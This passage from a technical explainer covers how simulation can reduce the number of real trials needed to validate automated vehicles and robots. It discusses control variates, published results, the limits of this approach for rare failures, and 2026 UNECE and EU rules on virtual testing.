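On average, the simulator's contribution to the two terms cancels, so even a bad simulator does not bias the estimate when $\beta$ is fixed in advance. A good one makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in $F_i$ also appears in $G_i$ and disappears from the difference. Statisticians call $G$ a *control variate*. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of $\beta$,

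$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, the variance falls by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, and the tester needs that many times fewer real trials. The factor is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 for 0.9, and 50 for 0.99.

Luo and colleagues measured how close an automated car came to other vehicles at intersections. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives and can render the scene from new camera positions. With 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated one, and 781 additional simulated drives, they got the precision of 807 real drives. Real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, so the number of simulated drives limited the precision. Unlimited simulation could in principle have reduced the number of real drives needed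 by a factor of 100. This simulator rebuilds drives that have already taken place with the same driving software, so few other simulators will match reality as closely.

Badithela and colleagues tested two learned controllers for a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and other objects. Their estimator is similar but always sets $\beta$ to 1. If the real and simulated results have equal variance, the estimator helps only when their correlation exceeds 0.5.

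| Test | Correlation | Real trials used | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, driving at intersections | 0.995 | 138 | 83% |
| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 0.07 | 200 | almost none |
| The same robot, with a learned correction | 0.62 | 200 | 6% |
| Badithela and colleagues, first arm controller | 0.72 | 60 | over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues, second arm controller | 0.59 | 60 | over 20% |
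| The same controller, easier starting positions | −0.05 | 60 | none |

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. They report that reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this figure excludes the real trials used to train the model. When those are included, 200 real trials combined with simulation gave the same precision as about 212 real trials alone.

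The two studies also differ in what they guarantee. Luo and colleagues calculate the margin of error from a variance estimated from the same few real trials. Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals calculated this way may miss the true value too often. When they used a second simulator in place of reality to check, the control-variate intervals became less reliable as they added simulated runs. The intervals from their own method are valid for any number of trials, provided the scenes are drawn at random from the conditions of interest. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to delicate robot tasks, with a simulator that reconstructs real scenes in 3D.

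The correction also works between two simulators. In another test, Luo and colleagues combined a simulator in which other road users follow fixed paths with a more compute-intensive one in which they react to the car. For one measure of driving accuracy, this cut the number of runs of the second simulator from 715 to 350, and a learned correction reduced it to 303.

### Why rare failures still need many real trials

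Luo and colleagues say their method covers only averages, and they leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. A failure probability is an average of zeros and ones, so the formula still applies, but the method saves much less when failures are rare.

Suppose the simulator and reality have the same failure probability $p$, and a share $a$ of the real failures also occur in the simulator. For rare failures the correlation is then about $a$, and a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes

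$$n\approx\frac{1-a^2}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

real trials, even with unlimited simulation. If the simulator reproduces 90% of the real failures, measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes 19 million real trials instead of 100 million. The number still grows as $1/p$. For the car on black ice, the simulator reproduces only one real crash in 101, the correlation is about 0.1, and the saving is 1%.

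The tester wouldn't know that the correlation was so low. In 10,000 paired trials of that car, there is a 90% chance that no crash occurs in reality or in the simulator. If none does, the average difference is zero, and the "corrected" estimate with $\beta=1$ remains one in 10 million.

The safety margin has the same limitation. To certify a limit of one in a million, the tester has to show that $\eta$, the share of runs in which reality is worse than the simulator by more than the margin, is itself below one in a million. By the rule of three, this takes 3 million real trials in which the margin always holds. A tester who could run that many real trials could certify the controller without a simulator. Fewer trials are enough only if the tester makes an assumption about how often large gaps occur, for instance that the differences between simulated and real scores follow a bell curve. A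 few hundred trials can't confirm such an assumption.

Testers can also choose real trials deliberately, for example by staging the most dangerous simulated scenes on a test track. Badithela and colleagues propose concentrating real trials where the simulator is least accurate, and Luo and colleagues suggest treating deliberately chosen scenes as a form of importance sampling. Deliberate choice could greatly reduce the number of real trials needed for failures that already appear in the simulator, but it would not reveal the crashes on black ice unless testers thought to put ice on the track.

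### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

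A late amendment to the technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. Under the draft, authorities would also judge whether test environments are suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

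*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the European Union's 2022 rules for automated driving in March 2026. The original text, published on EUR-Lex, requires a manufacturer to compare the simulator with reality in scenarios that cover the intended operating conditions as far as possible, and to find out which parameters affect the results most. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, calculate how much uncertainty this causes in the results, and add safety margins accordingly. The approval authority reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests.

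This part of the EU rules sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulator and reality. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and must justify it for the purpose of the test. The rules also require enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A good set of comparisons with reality can make this plausible for common situations, but no feasible number of comparisons can establish it for a failure that happens once in a million runs.

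Documenting the limitations helps with known omissions. If the manufacturer states that the simulator has no ice, the authority can demand other evidence for icy roads or keep the car off them. The EU rules rely on reports from cars in use to reveal omissions that nobody has noticed. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and submit a performance report every year. A fleet making 1,000 runs a day under the conditions of the black-ice example would take about ten months to reach a 95% chance of at least one crash.
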